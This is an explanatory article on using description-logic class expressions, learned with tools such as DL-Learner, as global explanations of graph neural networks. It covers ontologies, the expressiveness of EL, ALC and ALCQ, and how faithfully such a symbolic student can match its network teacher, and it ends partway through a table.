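# Class expressions in description logic as global explanations of graph neural networks, and their fidelity

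## Graph neural networks, ontologies and class expressions

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph, a set of nodes connected by edges, and predicts something about the graph or its nodes. Such networks predict the properties of molecules, recommend products and forecast traffic. They compute each prediction through layers of numerical weights, and people cannot tell from the weights why the network made it. One remedy is to train a second, symbolic learner on the network's predictions. This learner returns a class expression, a description-logic formula such as "compound that has some nitrogen dioxide group", which should describe every graph or node that the network puts in a given class. Description logics are formal languages for stating what kinds of things a domain contains and how they relate to each other. The World Wide Web Consortium based its Web Ontology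 Language, OWL, on them.

### Message passing

Every node starts with a vector of numbers. In a molecule, where the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds, the vector may simply record which element the atom is. Each layer of the network then computes a new vector for every node. Cuenca Grau, Feng and Wałęga (2025), in *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic*, write the general form of a layer in one line, which in slightly simpler notation is:

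h′(v) = comb( h(v), agg{ h(w) : w is a neighbour of v } )

Here h(v) is the node's current vector and h′(v) its new one. The function agg turns the neighbours' vectors, however many there are, into a single vector, and comb merges that vector with the node's own. *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (Morris and Horrocks, 2025) studies networks in which comb multiplies both vectors by weight matrices, adds a constant vector and applies a non-linear function. Each type of edge has its own matrix. Training sets the weights. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) showed that at least eight earlier models fit a scheme of this kind, and the name "message passing" is still used.

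The choice of agg affects what a layer can distinguish. Suppose a node has three neighbours with the vectors (3, 2), (2, 4) and (2, 4). Their sum is (7, 10), their mean is (7/3, 10/3) and their entry-by-entry maximum is (3, 4). Without one of the two identical neighbours, the sum is (5, 6) but the maximum is still (3, 4). A layer that takes the maximum therefore cannot distinguish one such neighbour from two, which limits the classes that a network of such layers can pick out.

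After one layer, a node's vector depends on its immediate neighbours, and after two layers it also depends on their neighbours. In a three-layer network applied to a molecule, an atom's final vector depends on everything within three bonds of it. For node classification, such as deciding whether a bank account in a network of payments is fraudulent, the network turns each node's final vector into a label. Graph classification, such as deciding whether a molecule causes mutations, also needs a readout that combines the vectors of all the nodes into one vector for the whole graph. The readout can be a simple sum, as in *Introduction to Graph Neural Networks for Machine Learning Engineers* (2024).

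### Ontologies

A symbolic learner cannot work on vectors. It needs statements, and an ontology supplies them: a set of logical statements, some of them general axioms about a domain and others facts about individuals, which are the named objects in it. Himmelhuber, Grimm and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Sub-Symbolic and Symbolic Methods for Explainability*, give a five-line excerpt from a chemical ontology:

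| Line | Statement | Meaning | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carbon ⊑ Atom | Carbons are atoms | General axiom |
| 2 | Ring_Size_5 ⊑ RingStructure, and Hetero_aromatic_5_ring ⊑ Ring_Size_5 | Five-membered rings are a kind of ring structure, and the hetero-aromatic type is a kind of five-membered ring | General axiom |
| 3 | Nitrogen(feature_100_5) | The individual feature_100_5 is a nitrogen | Fact |
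| 4 | Compound(graph_100) | The individual graph_100 is a compound | Fact |
| 5 | hasAtom(graph_100, feature_100_5) | The compound has that nitrogen as an atom | Fact |

The sign ⊑ means "is a subclass of". Carbon, Compound and the rest are class names, and hasAtom is a role, a relation between two individuals (called a "property" in OWL). The whole molecule is an individual here, as are its atoms, so a class expression can describe molecules. Logicians call the general part of an ontology the TBox and the factual part the ABox.

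The general axioms imply things that the facts don't record. If another fact put an individual in the class Hetero_aromatic_5_ring, line 2 would imply that it is also a ring structure. Such a consequence is called an entailment, which means that it is true in every situation the ontology allows. The five lines do not entail that feature_100_5 is an atom, because line 1 covers carbons and no line covers nitrogens, so a program will not draw this conclusion even though a chemist would assume it.

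### Class expressions

A class expression builds a new class from class names and roles. Its meaning is precise because each class name stands for a set of individuals, each role for a set of ordered pairs, and each connective for an operation on these sets. Logicians write expressions in symbols, while the Manchester syntax for OWL uses near-English words. In the table, C and D are any class expressions and r is any role.

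| Connective | Logical notation | Manchester syntax | Individuals in the resulting set |
|---|---|---|---|
| and | C ⊓ D | C and D | Those in both C and D |
| or | C ⊔ D | C or D | Those in C, in D, or in both |
| not | ¬C | not C | All those outside C |
| some | ∃r.C | r some C | Every x with at least one pair (x, y) in r where y is in C |
| only | ∀r.C | r only C | Every x for which each pair (x, y) in r has y in C |
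| at least n | ≥n r.C | r min n C | Every x with pairs (x, y) in r for at least n different y in C |

Description logics differ in which of these connectives they allow. EL has "and" and "some". ALC adds "or", "not" and "only", and ALCQ adds counting. The connectives overlap, since "some" is the same as "at least 1", as Morris and Horrocks note, and "r only C" is the same as "not (r some (not C))". Newcomers can miss that an individual with no r-partners satisfies "r only C" for any C, because it has no partner outside C. Unlike "some", "only" can also stop holding for an individual when a single fact is added.

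An invented case from Köhler and Heindorf (2024), in *Utilizing Description Logics for Global Explanations of Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks*, shows the connectives working together. In a network of bank accounts, an asset account is fraudulent if and only if it sends money to at least two different accounts, each of them business or private, that in turn send money to a criminal account. With "pays" as the role, the class of fraudulent accounts is

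Asset ⊓ ≥2 pays.((Business ⊔ Private) ⊓ ∃pays.Criminal)

or, in Manchester syntax,

Asset and (pays min 2 ((Business or Private) and (pays some Criminal)))

Take a small graph of eight accounts:

| Account | Type | Pays |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | Asset | b1, b2 |
| a2 | Asset | b1, p1 |
| a3 | Asset | b1, p2, c1 |
| b1 | Business | c1 |
| b2 | Business | c1 |
| p1 | Private | c1 |
| p2 | Private | nobody |
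| c1 | Criminal | nobody |

We evaluate the expression from the inside out. The accounts that pay a criminal are a3, b1, b2 and p1. The business or private accounts are b1, b2, p1 and p2. Both sets contain b1, b2 and p1, which we call go-betweens. The next step is to find the accounts that pay at least two go-betweens. Account a1 pays b1 and b2, and a2 pays b1 and p1, so both qualify. Account a3 pays three accounts, but only b1 is a go-between, since p2 makes no payments and c1 is the criminal. Both a1 and a2 are asset accounts, so the expression selects exactly these two.

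On the same graph, "pays only Criminal" picks out b1, b2 and p1, and also p2 and c1, because they pay nobody. Reading these sets off the table assumes that any payment missing from it never happened, an assumption that a standard OWL reasoner does not make.

### Local and global explanations

Many methods for explaining graph neural networks give local explanations, which account for the label of a single node or graph, usually by marking a small part of the input as important. GNNExplainer, an early and widely used local method, looks for the subgraph and the few node features that carry the most information about the network's prediction. In a molecule, it may highlight six carbons in a ring, or a nitrogen with two oxygens. Himmelhuber and colleagues point out that the user still has to recognise these as a carbon ring and a nitrogen dioxide group.

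A global explanation of a label describes what the nodes or graphs that receive it have in common. Local explanations do not provide this by themselves. According to Himmelhuber (2024), in *Combining Symbolic and Sub-symbolic Methods for explaining Graph Neural Networks*, users struggle to form an overall picture of a model from individual cases and to judge how typical a given case is. Some methods generalise from local explanations automatically. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, compute for each node a minimal set of node-feature pairs that suffices to preserve its predicted class, train decision trees on these sets, and extract global rules from the trees. Other methods, such as XGNN, construct a new graph that the network scores highly for the class and use that graph as the explanation.

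A single graph is a poor vehicle for a global explanation, though, and the fraud case shows why. Draw an asset account that pays one business and one private account, both of which pay a criminal. In EL this picture becomes

Asset ⊓ ∃pays.(Business ⊓ ∃pays.Criminal) ⊓ ∃pays.(Private ⊓ ∃pays.Criminal)

and on the eight accounts it finds a2 but misses a1, whose go-betweens are both businesses. The picture has no way to express "business or private". Drawing two businesses instead does not help either. Two "some" clauses with the same content do not require two different accounts, so b1 satisfies both of them at once and a3 comes out as fraudulent.

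A stricter convention could require that different nodes in the drawing match different accounts. A picture with two businesses would then mean "at least two businesses", but covering the whole class would take three pictures: two businesses, two private accounts, and one of each. "At least five" would take six. No single picture would express the "or". Under either convention, no picture can express "pays no criminal directly", because a picture matches wherever its nodes and edges occur, whatever else the account does. Class expressions can state alternatives, counts and absences with "or", "min" and "not". Köhler and Heindorf argue for explanations in ALCQ on these grounds, since common graph neural networks can learn classes that involve all three. Their implementation supports only EL, and they leave the rest to future work, so it cannot yet produce the correct expression for their own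 example.

### Teacher and student

One way to get a class expression from a network is to fit the expression to the network's predictions, using them as labels. The network is then the teacher, and the symbolic classifier is the student. This approach predates graph neural networks. In the 1990s, *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* by Craven and Shavlik treated finding a readable description of a trained network as a learning problem, in which the target is the function the network computes rather than the truth about the world.

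The TREPAN algorithm grows a decision tree, using the network as an oracle. It generates new inputs, with feature values drawn from the distributions in the training data, and has the network label them. An ordinary tree learner has fewer examples left at each level of the tree, but TREPAN can generate as many as it needs. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 examples before choosing each test in the tree. At each step, it expands the node with the greatest expected gain in agreement with the network.

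Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four data sets: congressional votes, heart disease and two problems in DNA analysis. Trees with an average of nine to twelve tests gave the same label as the network on 85.7% to 95.9% of the test cases. The trees were also good classifiers. On the heart-disease data they gave the true label in 81.8% of cases, compared with 84.5% for the network and 71.0% for C4.5, a standard algorithm that learned its trees directly from the data. In recognizing promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, the trees matched the true label more often than they matched the network's label (87.6% of cases compared with 85.7%).

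Sarker, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies*, proposed class expressions in ALC as the student's language, mainly because an ontology can make explanations shorter. If a network's behaviour requires one rule for oaks and another for maples, and both are trees in the ontology, a single rule about trees can replace the two, though it also covers birches, which the original rules did not. They used DL-Learner, which takes an ontology, positive examples and negative examples, and searches for class expressions that cover all the positives and none of the negatives. Its search favours short expressions and by default returns approximate ones when it finds no perfect fit. On a classic puzzle about two groups of toy trains, it returns "hasCar some (Closed and Short)", which requires one car that is both closed and short, so a train with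 one long closed car and one short open car would not qualify.

Sarker and colleagues first tested their method on six photographs, with three of outdoor warehouses as positive examples and three of indoor warehouses as negative examples. Each photograph became an individual, linked by the role "contains" to the objects listed for it in the data set's annotations. A general-purpose ontology of about 25,000 terms supplied the background knowledge. The scene labels came with the data set, but Sarker and colleagues assumed for the test that a trained network had produced them. They presented the results as very preliminary, and the test provides little evidence about explaining networks. It did show that the method can produce readable class expressions from labels, and in 2021 Himmelhuber and colleagues applied the same kind of learner to the predictions of a real graph neural network.

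DL-Learner returned ten class expressions for the six photographs, including "contains some Window", "contains some Road", "contains some Building" and "contains only (not Ceiling)". Each of these four separates the photographs perfectly. In a later test, with market scenes as positives and warehouses and workrooms as negatives, DL-Learner found "contains some SentientAgent". All the market pictures show people. One of the warehouse pictures also shows a man, driving a forklift, but he is missing from the annotations. The expression therefore fits the annotations, but an image network works from the pixels, which include the man.

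We therefore need to ask whether such a student agrees with its teacher, especially on cases it did not learn from, and whether agreement makes the student's expression an explanation of what the teacher does. For the warehouse photographs, four different expressions each match all the labels, but a network that had produced those labels could have relied on the windows, the road, the missing ceiling, or the colour of the daylight, for which the ontology had no individual.

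## Writing the graphs as an ontology and choosing the logic

A class expression can use only the terms in the ontology, so an explanation of the warehouse photographs could not mention daylight, which the ontology does not name. Two decisions therefore come before learning: which parts of a graph become individuals, classes and roles, and which connectives the learner may use. Both limit how closely the learned expression can match the graph neural network, however good the learner is.

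### Turning a molecule into statements

The graph neural network receives a molecule as an adjacency matrix, which records which atoms share a bond, and a feature matrix, which records the element of each atom. Himmelhuber and colleagues turn these matrices into an ontology with an algorithm that needs three functions. A type function assigns a class to each individual, such as Compound, Bond or Carbon. A role function assigns a role to each pair of individuals, such as hasBond to a molecule and one of its edges. A structure function maps the name of each substructure on a fixed list to code that searches the matrices for it. Someone has to write these functions by hand once for each domain, and the difficulty varies by domain.

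The algorithm starts with an empty ontology and goes through the graphs one at a time:

1. It creates an individual for the whole graph and adds a fact that states its class.
2. For every edge, it creates an individual and adds two facts, one that states the edge's class and one that links the graph to the edge.
3. It does the same for every entry in the list of node features.
4. For every substructure on the list, it runs the detection code. Each occurrence becomes an individual with a class and a link from the graph, and the algorithm records which edges the occurrence consists of.

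The general axioms of a chemical ontology then join these facts.

A methyl group, which is a carbon bonded to three hydrogens, makes a small example. Suppose that it belongs to molecule 1 and that the feature list has one entry per atom. The algorithm adds 17 facts for it, counting the one about the molecule itself:

| Step | Facts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Graph | Compound(graph_1) | 1 |
| Edges | Bond(edge_1_2) and hasBond(graph_1, edge_1_2), and the same for edge_1_3 and edge_1_4 | 6 |
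| Features | Carbon(feature_1_1) and hasAtom(graph_1, feature_1_1), and the same for three individuals in the class Hydrogen | 8 |
| Substructure | Methyl(structure_1_1_1) and hasStructure(graph_1, structure_1_1_1) | 2 |

The algorithm also stores a two-way map between structure_1_1_1 and the set of its three edges. If a program later finds that molecule 1 satisfies "hasStructure some Methyl", it can look up structure_1_1_1 in the reverse map and retrieve edge_1_2, edge_1_3 and edge_1_4. For an individual with no entry, such as a single atom, the reverse map returns the individual itself. Himmelhuber and colleagues use the reverse map to compare a class expression with the edges and node features that GNNExplainer marks.

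None of the 17 facts records which atoms an edge joins. Every role goes from the individual for the whole graph to one of its parts, so the ontology lists a molecule's parts but not how they are arranged. For example, ethanol and dimethyl ether both have two carbons, six hydrogens, one oxygen and eight bonds. Without substructures, the algorithm would write the same facts for both, apart from the names of the individuals, and no combination of class names and roles could tell them apart. A graph neural network can tell them apart with a single layer and a readout, because the oxygen has two carbon neighbours in dimethyl ether but a carbon and a hydrogen in ethanol.

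The detection code has to make up for this. If Methyl is on the list, the ontology contains two methyl groups for the ether and one for ethanol, so "hasStructure min 2 Methyl" covers only the ether, while "hasStructure some Methyl" still covers both molecules.

### Node types as classes and edge types as roles

For node classification, Köhler and Heindorf use a more direct translation. Every node becomes an individual, its type becomes a class, and each edge becomes a pair in a role named after the edge's type. The bank accounts in the previous section already had this form. Nobody has to write mapping functions, because the data include a type for every node and edge.

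The direct translation keeps the arrangement of the graph, and a learner can follow edges from node to node by nesting one role inside another. On a molecule, with "bond" as the role, the expression

Carbon and (bond min 3 Hydrogen)

picks out the carbon of every methyl group. A learner could find this pattern even if nobody had thought of methyl groups. In the ontology of Himmelhuber and colleagues, nesting gains nothing, since no role leads onwards from an atom or a bond. All knowledge of how atoms connect has to come from the list of substructures.

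The direct translation has no expression for "lies on a ring of six carbons", and the networks have the same limitation for the same reason. *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Wałęga and Cuenca Grau, 2026) describes it using a construction called unravelling, which lists every path of up to L steps from a node, including paths that double back or go round a ring. These paths form a tree, which contains no rings. A network with L layers and no readout gives the node the same label in the tree as in the original graph, and so does a class expression that nests at most L roles.

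### Missing names, surplus names and numbers

If an ontology describes the arrangement of atoms only through a list of substructures, a substructure missing from the list cannot appear in an explanation. One of the class expressions that Himmelhuber and colleagues learned is "hasStructure some Phenanthrene", which refers to a structure of three fused rings that strongly indicates mutagenic potency. The learner could return this expression only because the ontology included the name Phenanthrene. Without it, the learner would have returned the best available substitute, perhaps a six-carbon ring, and nothing in the output would have shown that a better name was missing. If a student agrees poorly with its teacher, the search may have failed or the ontology may lack the right name, and a user cannot tell which from the score alone. In her thesis, Himmelhuber concludes that modelling explanations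 requires a certain level of domain expertise.

The list can also contain names for things that the network cannot detect. Decalin and bicyclopentyl each have ten carbons, but decalin has two six-membered rings that share a bond, while bicyclopentyl has two five-membered rings with a bond between them. Each atom of one molecule has a counterpart in the other with the same tree of paths. A message-passing network that receives only the elements and the bonds must therefore give both molecules the same output, no matter how many layers it has. The expression "hasStructure some Carbon_5_ring" covers bicyclopentyl but not decalin, so a student that uses it gives a different output from its teacher on one of the two.

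Such an expression can still agree with the network on most real molecules, because rings often occur with features that message passing can detect. For example, the carbons in a benzene ring carry fewer hydrogens than those in a saturated ring. The explanation then mentions the ring, even though the network is responding to the hydrogens.

Literals, the numbers and truth values that an ontology attaches to individuals, cause another kind of mismatch. The mutagenesis ontology that Himmelhuber and colleagues use has a true-or-false literal called hasThreeOrMoreFusedRings, which DL-Learner can use in an expression. The network never received this value. Its molecules came from a different source, and it would have to infer the fused rings from atoms and bonds. Himmelhuber and colleagues also tried giving the network common substructures from the ontology as extra yes-or-no features, which made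 its input more similar to DL-Learner's, but its accuracy fell by two percentage points.

Suppose a network flags every bank account with a balance above 8,000, while the ontology sorts accounts into LowBalance and HighBalance at 10,000. The student's best expression is "HighBalance", which misclassifies every account with a balance between the two figures. Including exact balances in the ontology would fix this, even if the network uses rescaled ones, because each threshold on one scale corresponds to a threshold on the other. Köhler and Heindorf's translation includes only node and edge types, so it would omit the balance.

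### The class expressions that networks can match

Even with perfect names, the choice of logic limits the student. *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues, 2020) shows which logical formulas a graph neural network can match exactly. It considers undirected graphs in which each node has one colour from a finite list, and networks that label every node as true or false. Its aggregate-combine networks consist of the layers described in the previous section, without a readout.

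A first-order node classifier is a formula of first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists", that is true or false of each node. A network captures the formula if, in every graph, its output is true at exactly the nodes where the formula holds. Barceló and colleagues proved that some aggregate-combine network captures a first-order node classifier if and only if the classifier can be written in graded modal logic.

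Graded modal logic builds formulas from the colours using "not", "and", and "at least n neighbours satisfy φ", where φ is another such formula. ALCQ has the same building blocks when colours are translated as class names and the edge relation as the role. "Or", "some" and "only" can be defined from these. The theorem therefore implies that the first-order node classifiers these networks can compute are exactly those that ALCQ class expressions can define.

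One half of the theorem turns any ALCQ expression into a network. The network's vectors have one entry for each part of the expression, and the entry ends up as 1 if the node satisfies that part and 0 if it doesn't. The layers use the function σ(x) = min(max(0, x), 1), which cuts every number off at 0 and 1. In the version by Cuenca Grau and colleagues, the entries come from simple sums, where c and d are the entries for C and D, and s is the number of r-partners in C:

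| Part of the expression | Entry |
|---|---|
| C ⊓ D | σ(c + d − 1) |
| ¬C | σ(1 − c) |
| ≥n r.C | σ(s − n + 1) |

In the fraud example, an asset account had to pay at least two go-betweens. Payments have a direction, so the sum runs over outgoing payments only. Account a1 pays two go-betweens, which gives σ(2 − 2 + 1) = 1, and a3 pays only one, which gives σ(1 − 2 + 1) = 0. The layers evaluate the expression from the inside out, as we did by hand.

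The other half is that any network classifier that can be written in first-order logic can also be written in ALCQ, whatever functions its layers use. Many networks have no equivalent ALCQ expression, because they compute something that first-order logic cannot express.

### Layers and nesting depth

The depth of a class expression is the largest number of roles nested inside each other. The fraud expression has depth two, because "pays some Criminal" sits inside "pays min 2". A network with L layers can match expressions of depth L at most. This follows from an argument adapted from Barceló and colleagues, which compares two chains of L + 2 nodes. All the nodes are red, except that the last node of the second chain is green. The first node is L + 1 steps from the last, so L layers cannot carry the difference in colour to it, and the network gives it the same label in both chains. But an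 expression with L + 1 nested roles, "r some (r some (… Green))", holds for the first node only in the second chain.

If the teacher has three layers, the learner need not search beyond depth three. Any deeper expression is either equivalent to one of depth three or less, or gives a different result from the teacher on some graph, even if no such graph occurs in the data.

For the same reason, these networks cannot compute "red, and some node anywhere in the graph is blue", although first-order logic can easily express it. Barceló and colleagues trained networks on this task with about 20% of the nodes in the true class, so a network could score about 80% by always predicting false. On line-shaped graphs, aggregate-combine networks with seven layers reached only 89%, even on the training data. A one-layer network with a readout over the whole graph reached 100%, including on test graphs larger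 than those in training. To match such a network, ALCQ needs a universal role, which links every individual to every other.

Graph classification always involves a readout, so the theorem about node classifiers doesn't apply to it directly. Pooling lets a network compute properties of the whole graph, such as its size. In *Logical Distillation of Graph Neural Networks*, Pluska, Welke and colleagues (2024) found a rule that classifies molecules in the AIDS data set with over 99% accuracy, based only on whether they have more or fewer than 12 nodes. They point out that explanations made of subgraphs cannot easily express such a rule. The ontology of Himmelhuber and colleagues can express it well because it links each molecule to all its parts. If every atom has its own individual, "hasAtom min 13 Thing" means "more than 12 atoms", where Thing is OWL's name for the class of everything, but EL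 and ALC have no equivalent expression.

### More red than blue neighbours

A network needs only one layer to compute the classifier "this node has more red neighbours than blue ones". The layer sums over the neighbours to count the reds and the blues, takes the difference using weights of 1 and −1, and puts the node in the class if the result is positive. *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* (2026) gives this comparison as an example of what sum aggregation and ordinary ReLU units can compute beyond first-order logic. *A Logic for Reasoning About Aggregate-Combine Graph Neural Networks* (2024) proves that no first-order formula expresses it, so no ALCQ expression does either.

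For ALCQ, a direct argument also shows which nodes the student gets wrong. Let k be the largest number in the student's expression. Take one node with k + 1 red and k blue neighbours, and another with k red and k + 1 blue, where the neighbours differ only in colour. The expression cannot distinguish k from k + 1, so either both nodes satisfy it or neither does. The network puts only the first node in the class, so the student must be wrong about one of them. With a larger k, the same error occurs at nodes with more neighbours.

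How much this matters depends on the data. Suppose that each node has between 0 and 9 red neighbours and between 0 and 9 blue ones, and that all 100 combinations are equally common. The best possible students then make these errors:

| Student's language | Best expression | Error |
|---|---|---|
| EL | r some Red | 45% |
| ALC | (r some Red) and not (r some Blue) | 36% |
| ALCQ, numbers up to 3 | 3 clauses joined by "or" | 21% |
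| ALCQ, numbers up to 5 | 5 clauses joined by "or" | 10% |
| ALCQ, numbers up to 9 | 9 clauses joined by "or" | 0% |

Each ALCQ clause has the form "(r min i Red) and not (r min i Blue)", with i running from 1 to the largest number allowed. With three clauses, the student is right whenever the node has fewer than three red neighbours or fewer than three blue ones. If there are at least three of each, it always outputs "no", which is wrong for 21 of the 100 combinations.

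The nine clauses in the last row agree with the network perfectly on these data, but they would give the wrong label to a node with ten red neighbours and nine blue ones. A held-out test set with the same range of neighbour counts would not reveal this error. The rule itself fits in half a line of English, but a reader would have to notice the pattern in the clauses to recover it.

A richer language can remove the error. The logic in *A Logic for Reasoning About Aggregate-Combine Graph Neural Networks* has terms that count the successors with a given property, and it can compare two such counts. Pluska and colleagues extend their counting logic to capture operations such as the mean. OWL has no connective that compares two counts, so its learners and reasoners would not work for a student written in either language.

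### Networks that fit smaller logics

Restricting the teacher is another way to avoid the error. The comparison of red and blue relies on a sum that grows with every neighbour. Cuenca Grau and colleagues study bounded networks, in which identical neighbours beyond the k-th make no difference. For example, a network can add up only the k largest values in each position of the neighbours' vectors. For the vectors (3, 2), (2, 4) and (2, 4) with k = 2, the result is (5, 8), and further copies of (2, 4) do not change it. When k = 1, the result is the maximum in each position.

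Bounded networks can be expressed in first-order logic. A bounded network with L layers has an equivalent ALCQ expression of depth at most L with numbers up to k, so a class expression with perfect fidelity always exists for it. If k = 1, an ALC expression is enough. Conversely, each ALCQ expression has an equivalent bounded network. The proof shows that a network gives two nodes the same vector if no ALCQ expression within these depth and number limits distinguishes them.

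The equivalent expression may be far too long to read, however, because it lists alternatives that together describe every kind of node the network accepts. Cuenca Grau and colleagues show that if N different vectors are possible before a layer, at most N · (k + 1)^N are possible after it. With two yes-or-no labels per node and maximum aggregation (k = 1), this allows 4 vectors at the start, 64 after one layer and about 10²¹ after two. A given network may use only a tiny part of this range, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a short expression.

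The 2026 results of Wałęga and Cuenca Grau concern monotonic networks. In these, larger inputs to a layer never lead to smaller outputs, which a designer can ensure by allowing only non-negative weights and suitable aggregation and activation functions. Adding a node, an edge or a label to the graph can then never turn a "yes" into a "no". The matching logics lack negation:

| Network | Matching class expressions |
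|---|---|
| Bounded aggregation | ALCQ |
| Maximum aggregation | ALC |
| Monotonic | Only "and", "or" and "at least n" |
| Monotonic with maximum aggregation | Only "and", "or" and "some" |

The fraud expression contains no negation, so a monotonic network can compute it. The network can't use maximum aggregation, however, because the expression requires two go-betweens and taking a maximum over neighbours doesn't count them.

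The proof for monotonic networks uses the trees of paths described above. A network may accept infinitely many of them, but Wałęga and Cuenca Grau show that among trees of limited height, only finitely many are minimal, and all the others can be built by adding to these. Each minimal tree has its own formula, and "or" joins the formulas. With maximum aggregation, each formula is an EL expression, so a finite set of EL expressions can match such a network exactly. Wałęga and Cuenca Grau (2026), in *Preservation Theorems for Unravelling-Invariant Classes*, prove the underlying results for directed graphs, the form that payments between accounts take.

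Few networks in use satisfy these conditions. Ordinary training produces both positive and negative weights, and sums and means are not bounded. The theorems also assume yes-or-no labels, and those for monotonic networks do not cover edge features or graph classification. The theorems are most useful to someone who can still choose the teacher's architecture and is willing to give up some flexibility so that a student can match the teacher.

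### Choosing among EL, ALC and ALCQ

For a trained network with sum or mean aggregation, ALCQ is in principle the best of the three, since only it contains every first-order node classifier that the network might compute. However, it requires a larger search. With ten class names and one role, there are ten clauses of the form "r some A" but fifty of the form "r min n A" for n up to five. This makes 45 pairs of "some" clauses and 1,225 pairs of counting clauses, although many of the counting pairs are redundant. The number of layers sets a firm limit on depth but not on n, so the user has to choose a maximum n, and a high maximum can lead to long lists of clauses like the nine above.

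ALC loses nothing if the teacher takes the maximum over neighbours. With other teachers it loses the counts, and in the fraud example the ALC expression wrongly includes a3. "Not" and "only" also make an expression depend on facts absent from the data, and programs differ in how they treat them.

EL expressions are short and describe only what is present in the graph. A set of them can make up for the missing "or", but they cannot express absences or counts, which loses 45% of the cases in the red and blue example. Still, searching EL takes little computation and its expressions are the easiest to check, so it makes sense to start there and add connectives one at a time, measuring agreement with the network on graphs the learner has not used. If agreement jumps when counting becomes available, the network's labels probably depend on a number of neighbours or parts, or on something that varies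 with it. If agreement stays the same, the EL expression is the better explanation because it is easier to read.

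## Learning class expressions from the network's predictions

Once the graphs are in an ontology and the user has chosen a logic, the learner's examples come from the network's predictions. To explain the class "mutagenic", Himmelhuber and colleagues run the network on every molecule and use those it labels mutagenic as positive examples and the rest as negative ones. *Concept learning in description logics using refinement operators* (Lehmann and Hitzler, 2009) defines the learner's task as finding, for a given ontology K, a class expression C that covers every positive example and no negative example. An expression covers an individual if K entails that the individual belongs to it.

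The learning problem uses only the predicted class, so a molecule predicted to be mutagenic with 51% probability counts as much as one with 99%. A network with several classes needs a separate learning problem for each class, with the members of all other classes as negative examples. Because the expressions are learned separately, a molecule may satisfy those for two classes or for none.

### Ten molecules

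Suppose that a network labels six of ten molecules mutagenic. All ten contain a six-carbon ring, and they differ as follows:

| Molecules | Network's label | Nitrogen atom | Nitrogen dioxide | Phenanthrene | Methyl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Mutagenic | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 5–6 | Mutagenic | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 7–8 | Not mutagenic | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 9–10 | Not mutagenic | No | No | No | No |

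The student should learn from the network's predictions, and training it on the true labels by mistake changes the result. Suppose laboratory tests found molecules 5 and 6 harmless, so the network is wrong about both. A student trained on the laboratory results has only molecules 1 to 4 as positives. The expression "hasStructure some Nitrogen_dioxide" then fits all 10 labels but agrees with the network on only 8. It correctly describes mutagenic substances, but it hides the fact that the network also flags phenanthrenes, which is the error a user would want to find.

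Himmelhuber and colleagues also ran DL-Learner as a standalone classifier to compare it with the network. It returned "hasStructure some Nitrogen_dioxide or hasThreeOrMoreFusedRings value true", with an accuracy of 65.76%, while the network reached 78% with the same training data. These accuracies are a poor measure of how often the two agree. Two classifiers with these accuracies on the same molecules may agree on as few as 44% or as many as 88% of them, depending on how often they make the same mistakes.

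### From Thing to more specific expressions

DL-Learner's search algorithms include the one Lehmann and Hitzler describe, now known as OCEL, and CELOE, which is adapted from it. Both start from Thing, the class of everything, and make it more specific step by step with a downward refinement operator. This operator turns a class expression into a set of others, each a subclass of the original, so a refinement can remove individuals but not add any.

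| Kind of step | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Replace Thing | Thing | hasStructure some Thing |
| Narrow a class name | hasStructure some Ring_Size_5 | hasStructure some Hetero_aromatic_5_ring |
| Widen a class name after "not" | not Hetero_aromatic_5_ring | not Ring_Size_5 |
| Add a clause | hasAtom some Nitrogen | (hasAtom some Nitrogen) and (hasStructure some Methyl) |
| Narrow a role | hasPart some Nitrogen | hasAtom some Nitrogen |
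| Raise a count | hasStructure some Methyl | hasStructure min 2 Methyl |

The operator follows the general axioms of the ontology. It reaches Hetero_aromatic_5_ring only through Ring_Size_5, so if Ring_Size_5 misses too many positives, the search never tries the more specific classes below it. The operator also skips combinations that the ontology rules out, such as a role for molecules applied to something that cannot be a molecule. In conditions that count partners, it uses no number higher than the most partners any individual has in the data.

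The operator can introduce "or" only where it replaces Thing. For example, it can derive "hasStructure some (Nitrogen_dioxide or Phenanthrene)" from "hasStructure some Thing", but not from "hasStructure some Nitrogen_dioxide", because the expression with "or" covers more molecules.

An ideal operator would reach every more specific expression, change the meaning at every step, and produce only finitely many refinements of each expression. Lehmann and Hitzler prove that no operator for ALC, or for the richer logics behind OWL, has all three properties, so they give up finiteness. Thing alone has infinitely many refinements because "or" can join any number of classes. The algorithm therefore generates refinements only up to a length limit, which it raises gradually. The length of an expression is the number of class names, role names, quantifiers and connectives in it, so "hasAtom some Nitrogen"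 has length three. Because the operator can reach the same expression by different routes, the algorithm sorts the parts of every expression into a fixed order to recognise duplicates. This sorting typically takes about 1% of the running time.

### The search tree and its scores

The expressions form a tree, with Thing at the root and the refinements of each expression as its children. The algorithm repeatedly picks the node with the highest score, raises its length limit by one, generates its refinements of the new length, and counts the positives and negatives each refinement covers.

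Lehmann, Auer and colleagues introduced CELOE, the Class Expression Learner for Ontology Engineering, in *Class expression learning for ontology engineering* (2011). They designed it to suggest definitions to people who edit ontologies and gave it a strong bias towards short expressions. In the source code, by Lehmann, a node's score with the default weights is

score = accuracy + 0.3 · gain − 0.1 · (n − 1) − 0.0001 · m

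Here, accuracy is the share of examples that the expression classifies correctly, gain is its accuracy minus that of its parent, n is the node's current length limit, and m is the number of refinements from its latest expansion. The root has no parent, so it receives a bonus of 0.1 instead of a gain. OCEL's main formula is accuracy + 0.5 · gain − 0.02 · n. One more unit of length therefore offsets ten percentage points of accuracy in CELOE, but only two in OCEL.

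Because n rises each time the algorithm expands a node, even a good node eventually stops having the highest score. In Lehmann and Völker's (2010) worked example in *Ontology Learning*, the score of the expression "Person" falls from 0.79 to 0.73 over five expansions, and the search then moves on to one of that expression's refinements.

These are some of the expressions that the search can meet for the ten molecules:

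| Expression | Length | Positives covered | Negatives covered | Accuracy |
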